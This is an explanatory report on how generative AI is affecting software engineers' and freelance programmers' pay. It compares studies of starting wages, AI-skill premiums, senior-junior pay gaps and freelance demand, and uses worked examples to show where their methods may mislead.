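Average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a company has 20 junior engineers who earn $100,000 each and 80 senior engineers who earn $160,000 each. The average is $148,000. If ten juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises 3.6%, to $153,333.

To remove this effect, a researcher can keep the mix fixed at 20% juniors and 80% seniors. The average is then $148,000 in both years. If juniors' pay had also fallen to $95,000, the fixed-mix average would have fallen to $147,000, but the ordinary average would still have risen to about $152,800.

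Something like this may have happened in computer systems design, where employment fell by 5%. If the people who left earned half the industry's average, their departure would have raised the average by 2.6%, less than a third of the industry's lead of almost 9% over national pay growth. Companies could have raised the average further by replacing juniors with seniors. But even if the company in the example replaced all 20 of its juniors, its average would rise by about 8%, still slightly less than the industry's lead. Some people in the industry therefore probably did get larger raises than workers elsewhere.

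The official pay figures for developers may also reflect a change in the mix of junior and experienced staff. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $71,280 in May 2022 and less than $82,460 in May 2025. That threshold rose 16%, while the median rose 7% and the threshold for the best-paid tenth rose 8%. Low-paid developers may have received larger raises, but the lower threshold would also rise if employers had fewer beginners. In that case, pay at the lower end could appear to improve while starting pay for juniors got worse.

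Azar and colleagues checked whether the new hires had changed. Adjusting for their sex, race, education and experience reduced the average fall in starting wages only slightly, from 5.8% to about 5.5%. This makes it less likely that employers in exposed occupations simply began hiring people who would have earned less anyway. But the data don't measure how good the new hires were at their jobs compared with people with similar backgrounds.

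### Why the studies disagree

| Source | Pay measured | Who or what it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, official data | Median pay of all workers | Occupations in the same industry |
| Azar and colleagues, Revelio data | Estimated starting wages, checked against adverts | Occupations in the same firm |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Actual base pay of full-time employees | Age groups and occupations at continuing firms |
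| Davis, occupations | Pay growth since late 2022 | Occupations across the economy |
| Davis, industries | Average weekly wages | Industries and the national average |

Starting wages should react before other wages because employers rarely cut the salaries of current employees but can offer new hires less. Suppose a firm pays 100 engineers $150,000 each, and in one year it replaces 15 of them with people who earn 10% less. Starting pay has fallen by 10%, but average pay has fallen by only 1.5%. A 10.8% fall in starting wages could therefore coexist with a small change in average pay across all employees.

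This explanation works less well for the youngest workers. Most employees aged 22 to 25 started their jobs recently, so lower starting wages should soon show up in their base pay. The explanation therefore seems to leave some of the disagreement between the payroll study and the Revelio data unresolved.

Revelio's starting wages are also estimates. The company predicts pay for each position from the employer, job title, location and seniority, using adverts, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey. If a firm gives the same job a lower-ranking title, the predicted wage may fall even though the pay hasn't changed. To check this, Azar and colleagues analysed the wages employers posted in adverts, which aren't estimates. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with an 8.7% fall in posted wages by 2026, so prediction errors can't easily explain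 the whole decline. Still, an advert shows what an employer offers, and a strong applicant may negotiate more.

For software, the result depends heavily on the comparison group. If a software company gives all its employees a 10% raise, their pay rises relative to the rest of the economy, and Davis's industry figures include the increase. Azar and colleagues compare the company's engineers with its less exposed employees, who got the same raise, so their estimate doesn't change. Pay in the software industry could therefore rise relative to pay elsewhere while pay in its most exposed jobs falls relative to other jobs at the same firm.

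The studies also measure exposure differently. Davis uses a 2021 index that predates ChatGPT and covers AI in general. The other two use ratings of what language models can do. None of the main estimates is based on data about which firms bought AI tools. When Azar and colleagues replaced their exposure scores with data on how people actually use Anthropic's models, starting wages still fell more in exposed occupations. But they treat this result as only descriptive, because pay may influence where people use AI.

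To measure the change in the software wage premium, researchers would need to track individual engineers and comparable workers in other occupations, recording their education, experience, location and total pay, including shares. They would also need to report new hires separately. They could then see whether graduates entering software now get a smaller pay advantage than those who entered in 2019, even if established engineers have kept theirs.

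These wage figures are all from the United States, where most employers are free to lower their offers to new staff. In countries such as Denmark, where collective agreements shape much of the pay system, employers may be less able to do this. The same fall in demand for junior engineers could then reduce hiring more, and starting wages less, than in the United States.

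## Pay differences within software: AI skills, seniority and freelance work

Average pay can hold steady while some engineers gain and others lose. Companies that sell advice or data to employers publish most of the recent figures on who is gaining, using job adverts and pay databases. Pay changes show up sooner on freelance platforms, because clients and freelancers agree a new price for each contract.

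### Adverts that ask for AI skills

The best-known estimate of the pay premium for AI skills comes from PwC, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI and staffing. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* puts the premium at 62%, up from 57% a year earlier, and at 84% in technology, media and telecoms. The data cover more than a billion job adverts in 27 countries, about 41% of them from the United States.

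PwC calculates the premium by comparing average advertised pay across a whole sector, between adverts that require at least one AI skill and all the others. PwC says it doesn't control for education, experience or location, and the method doesn't control for occupation either. PwC nevertheless describes the premium as the difference between similar workers, such as two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills.

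Suppose a telecoms company advertises ten engineering jobs at $150,000 and ten shop jobs at $40,000, and two of the engineering jobs require AI skills. The jobs requiring AI skills average $150,000 and the other 18 average about $88,900. PwC's method would give a premium of 69%, even though the company pays nothing extra for AI skills.

The results can also change quickly. *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (Employment Hero, 2026) reports that PwC's estimate of the UK premium rose from 11% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Employment Hero, which sells staff-management software, presents this as a tripling of the value of AI skills, but a change in which jobs mention AI seems at least as likely an explanation.

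MobiusEngine Jobs' *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year* compares narrower groups of jobs. The company, which sells job data and refers applicants to recruiters, analysed 7,492 US adverts from September and October 2026 that stated pay, using the midpoint of each range. Its "AI-titled" jobs are AI engineers, AI agent engineers and forward deployed engineers (who typically adapt a vendor's software for particular customers). Their median advertised pay was $170,500, 31% more than the $130,000 for data scientists, data engineers and data analysts.

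Part of that gap comes from differences between employers. At the 466 employers that advertised both kinds of job, the typical gap was 20%, and jobs with AI titles paid more at 331 of them. Even that 20% gap isn't purely a premium for AI skills, because a data analyst does different work from an AI engineer. The study also doesn't compare AI engineers with ordinary software engineers at the same employer.

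Machine-learning engineer, an older title for people who build and train models, had a higher median of $205,000. But of the 147 employers that advertised both, 62 paid more for AI titles, 62 paid more for machine-learning engineers, and 23 paid the same. The higher median came from the employers that use the machine-learning title, so an AI engineer's move to that title at the same employer is unlikely to bring a raise.

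Advertised salaries also leave out some of what employers offer. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports that Serval, an AI start-up, was offering engineers a $30,000 signing bonus. One start-up's offer is weak evidence about the market, but such bonuses could raise first-year pay without changing the advertised salary.

### What learning AI would add to a salary

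Azar and colleagues used professional profiles to compare workers in office and professional industries who started jobs in the same occupation, at the same firm and in the same metropolitan area. Those who reported generative AI skills had estimated starting wages about 8% to 9% higher than those who didn't.

| Source | Comparison | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | Adverts with and without AI skills in the same sector | 62% |
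| MobiusEngine Jobs | AI titles and data jobs at all employers | 31% |
| MobiusEngine Jobs | AI titles and data jobs at the same employer | 20% |
| Azar and colleagues | Workers with and without AI skills in the same firm, occupation and area | 8% to 9% |

The pay gap shrinks as the workers being compared become more similar, although the sources also cover different jobs. Even the last figure doesn't measure how much learning AI raises pay. Better engineers may have learned AI skills sooner, and would have earned more without them. People may also add AI skills to their profiles after getting a better job. Azar and colleagues therefore call the gap descriptive and warn against treating it as the effect of learning the skills.

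Their wage data are Revelio's estimates of starting pay, so two new hires with the same employer, job title, location and seniority should have the same estimated wage, whatever their AI skills. The 8% to 9% gap may therefore mainly show that people with AI skills get higher-ranking or better-paid job titles.

Workers with AI skills can earn a premium even when pay for their group as a whole is lower. Azar and colleagues found that starting wages were about 1.2% to 1.5% lower in groups where the share of workers with AI skills was 10 percentage points higher.

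Researchers could measure the return to learning AI by offering training to randomly chosen engineers and following their pay. Without such an experiment, even 8% is best treated as an optimistic estimate of how much a course would raise an engineer's pay.

### Are senior and junior pay pulling apart?

Payscale, which sells pay data to employers, reported annual wage growth of 6.9% in the technology industry for the second quarter of 2026, the highest of any industry. CIO Dive (2026) quotes its chief compensation strategist, Ruth Thomas, as saying that companies are rewarding more experienced staff and potentially automating lower-level jobs. She also said that large premiums for some specialised jobs were driving up the average. An industry average isn't enough to test these claims, because it combines junior and senior staff and includes people who aren't engineers.

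Companies seem to be employing relatively fewer junior engineers. Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026) uses staff records from more than 9,000 companies. Between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of software engineers in entry-level roles fell from 22.9% to 16.7%, while the share in senior roles rose from 9.1% to 11.6%. Pave sells pay data, but its article doesn't give salaries or stock awards by level.

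This shift would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise. If entry-level engineers earned $120,000, senior engineers $240,000 and everyone else $170,000, the change in Pave's shares would raise average pay by about 3% over the period. That is well below Payscale's 6.9% in a single year, so a similar shift probably wouldn't explain all of the industry's wage growth.

In occupations exposed to AI, starting wages fell more for junior positions than for senior ones, which is the best evidence that pay itself is diverging. The 2026 estimates by Azar and colleagues imply that the ratio of senior to junior pay rose by about 6%, though the senior estimate is uncertain. Senior starting wages in their data were already about 2.8 times junior ones, so a 6% increase would take the ratio to almost 3. But the figures cover many occupations, and software engineers may differ.

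Official figures, by contrast, show developers' pay growing faster at the bottom of the range than at the top, though a shortage of new juniors could have caused that. Base pay also diverged much less than employment in payroll records.

MobiusEngine Jobs' adverts show a large experience premium in AI jobs, but only at one point in time.

| Experience required | AI titles | Data jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
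| 0 to 2 years | $110,000 | $93,900 | 17% |
| 2 to 5 years | $147,000 | $110,000 | 34% |
| 5 to 10 years | $173,928 | $143,450 | 21% |
| 10 years or more | $198,925 | $162,050 | 23% |

Advertised pay for the most experienced group was 81% higher than for beginners in AI jobs and 73% higher in data jobs. Repeating the analysis each year would show whether these premiums are growing.

None of these sources reports share awards by level, so the gap in total pay between senior and junior engineers could be widening even if the salary gap isn't. For now, the evidence that employers favour senior engineers in hiring is much stronger than the evidence that the pay gap is widening.

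### Cloud and infrastructure specialists

Evidence on cloud specialists' pay is even more limited. MobiusEngine Jobs has no category for them, and neither Pave's figures nor Payscale's industry average separates them from other staff. The Stack Overflow estimates from 2023 put Kubernetes skills near the top of the software pay range, but they don't cover changes since then.

Freelance adverts give some information about demand. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, studied adverts on Upwork, a large freelance platform. The share of all adverts that were for network and system administration fell by 0.14 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, to 0.8%. Cloud infrastructure work's share of AI-related adverts also fell between 2023 and 2025. But a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, and it doesn't show what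 those jobs pay. Companies may also be reluctant to give freelancers access to their live systems, so most cloud work probably never appears on Upwork.

### More work for web developers, or less?

Early studies of freelance programming reached opposite conclusions. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) used work histories from a large, unnamed international platform to compare web developers with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could do little of. They matched freelancers with similar experience, prices and ratings. The data cover six months before ChatGPT's release and the first ten months of 2023.

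Relative to the designers, web developers took on 6.4% more jobs, and their measured earnings rose by about 66%. Gains were similar for more and less experienced developers, but larger for developers in the United States than for those elsewhere.

The earnings figure is probably far too high. Most freelancers on the platform earned nothing in most months, and the calculation uses logarithms, which don't exist for zero, so researchers usually add $1 to every amount. Suppose a group earns $1,000 in 22% of months and nothing in the rest. If the share of months with earnings rises to 29.4%, the group's income grows by a third, but the calculation gives 67%. When Qiao and colleagues built the comparison group differently, the estimated gains fell to about 4% for jobs and 23% for earnings.

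Other researchers found less demand for programming. The Decoder reports on a study of 1.4 million adverts posted on a major freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Adverts for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to adverts for more manual work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the same fall for software and web development specifically. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) summarises the findings of Liu and colleagues, who found fewer jobs and clients in coding on Upwork.

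These results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Qiao and colleagues followed freelancers who were already active, while the other two studies looked at adverts or jobs across the market. Established freelancers could win more jobs in a shrinking market if newcomers won fewer. However, Knowledge at Wharton describes research that found many more freelancers began bidding for software work after ChatGPT, and that established freelancers responded by bidding for proportionally fewer contracts worth over $1,000.

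Changes in demand also vary by type of programming. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025) reports that demand rose by 24% for machine-learning programming and nearly tripled for chatbot development, but fell for novices. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, which describes an analysis of over three million freelance jobs, reports that demand for simple programming fell.

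### When better AI stops helping freelancers

Qiao and colleagues explain how AI could first help freelancers and later hurt them. AI lowers the cost of doing a job, but it also lets some clients do the job themselves. In their model, each freelancer's amount of work is:

$$q = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{b(n+1)}$$

Here *a* is the share of the job's tasks that AI can do, *c* is the freelancer's cost without AI, and *n* is the number of freelancers. *S*(*a*) measures how much clients are willing to pay, which falls as AI improves, and *b* measures how quickly the price falls when freelancers offer more work.

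Suppose *c* is 40 and *S*(*a*) is 100 − 60*a*<sup>2</sup>. When AI can do a third of the tasks, each freelancer has 11% more work than without AI. Beyond that point, which Qiao and colleagues call the "inflection point", clients' willingness to pay falls faster than the freelancer's costs, so the amount of work falls. When AI can do all the tasks, each freelancer has a third less work than without AI.

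Their data suggest that translators had already passed that point when ChatGPT came out, while web developers had not. Web developers saw no clear further gain or loss after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Information security freelancers had about 11% more jobs after ChatGPT and then 6% fewer after GPT-4, though the evidence for the drop is weak. The data end in October 2023, long before AI agents could build a whole website, so web developers may have passed it since then.

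### Cheaper freelancers and larger projects

In more recent data, clients pay less attention to freelancers' qualifications. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts fell by about 7% in the occupation most exposed to AI, relative to one with no exposure. The gap was almost 10% in the final year.

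Siddiq and Zhang used freelancers' profiles, education, work history, client reviews and hourly rates to predict how many contracts each would get. In occupations exposed to AI, every factor except the hourly rate became less important to the prediction. Part of that decline is automatic, because the importance scores add up to predicted demand, which also fell. But demand also shifted towards freelancers with weaker profiles and, by the final year, towards those who charged less. The researchers interpret this as "commoditization", in which clients see freelancers as more interchangeable because AI makes their output more alike.

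The study covers all kinds of freelance work, and its most exposed occupation is translation, so the effect on programmers could be smaller. It also has only one hourly rate for each freelancer, from March 2026, so it can show clients moving to cheaper freelancers but not whether a particular programmer had to cut prices.

AI can also create larger freelance projects without raising hourly pay much. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI, which sells AI models, and Upwork, which makes money from freelance hiring. They compared adverts involving AI skills, tools or output with others in the same work category and month. AI-related projects had fixed budgets 52% higher, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

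At those rates and hours, an AI-related contract would pay about 43% more in total, almost entirely because it involves more hours. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to how much more a freelancer would earn per hour by adding AI skills. These figures also cover all kinds of freelance work. Within software, mobile development's share of Upwork's adverts rose by 2.27 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while web development's share fell by 1.98 points.

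### Why salaried engineers may fare differently

Freelance clients have moved towards people with weaker profiles, while employers ask for more experience. This may be because a freelancer often delivers something a client can judge on its own, such as a finished website. An employer also has to maintain the code for years, so it has more reason to pay for experience.

Freelancers also compete with people around the world for each contract, and a client who can do the work with AI may not post another. By contrast, employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, and their knowledge of the company's own systems is hard to replace. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers lack the institutional protections that many employees have, so losing work can push them to put immediate earnings ahead of learning.

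A freelancer paid by the hour also loses income as soon as AI shortens a job, unless more work comes in. A salaried engineer's pay might not be affected until the next salary review or job search.
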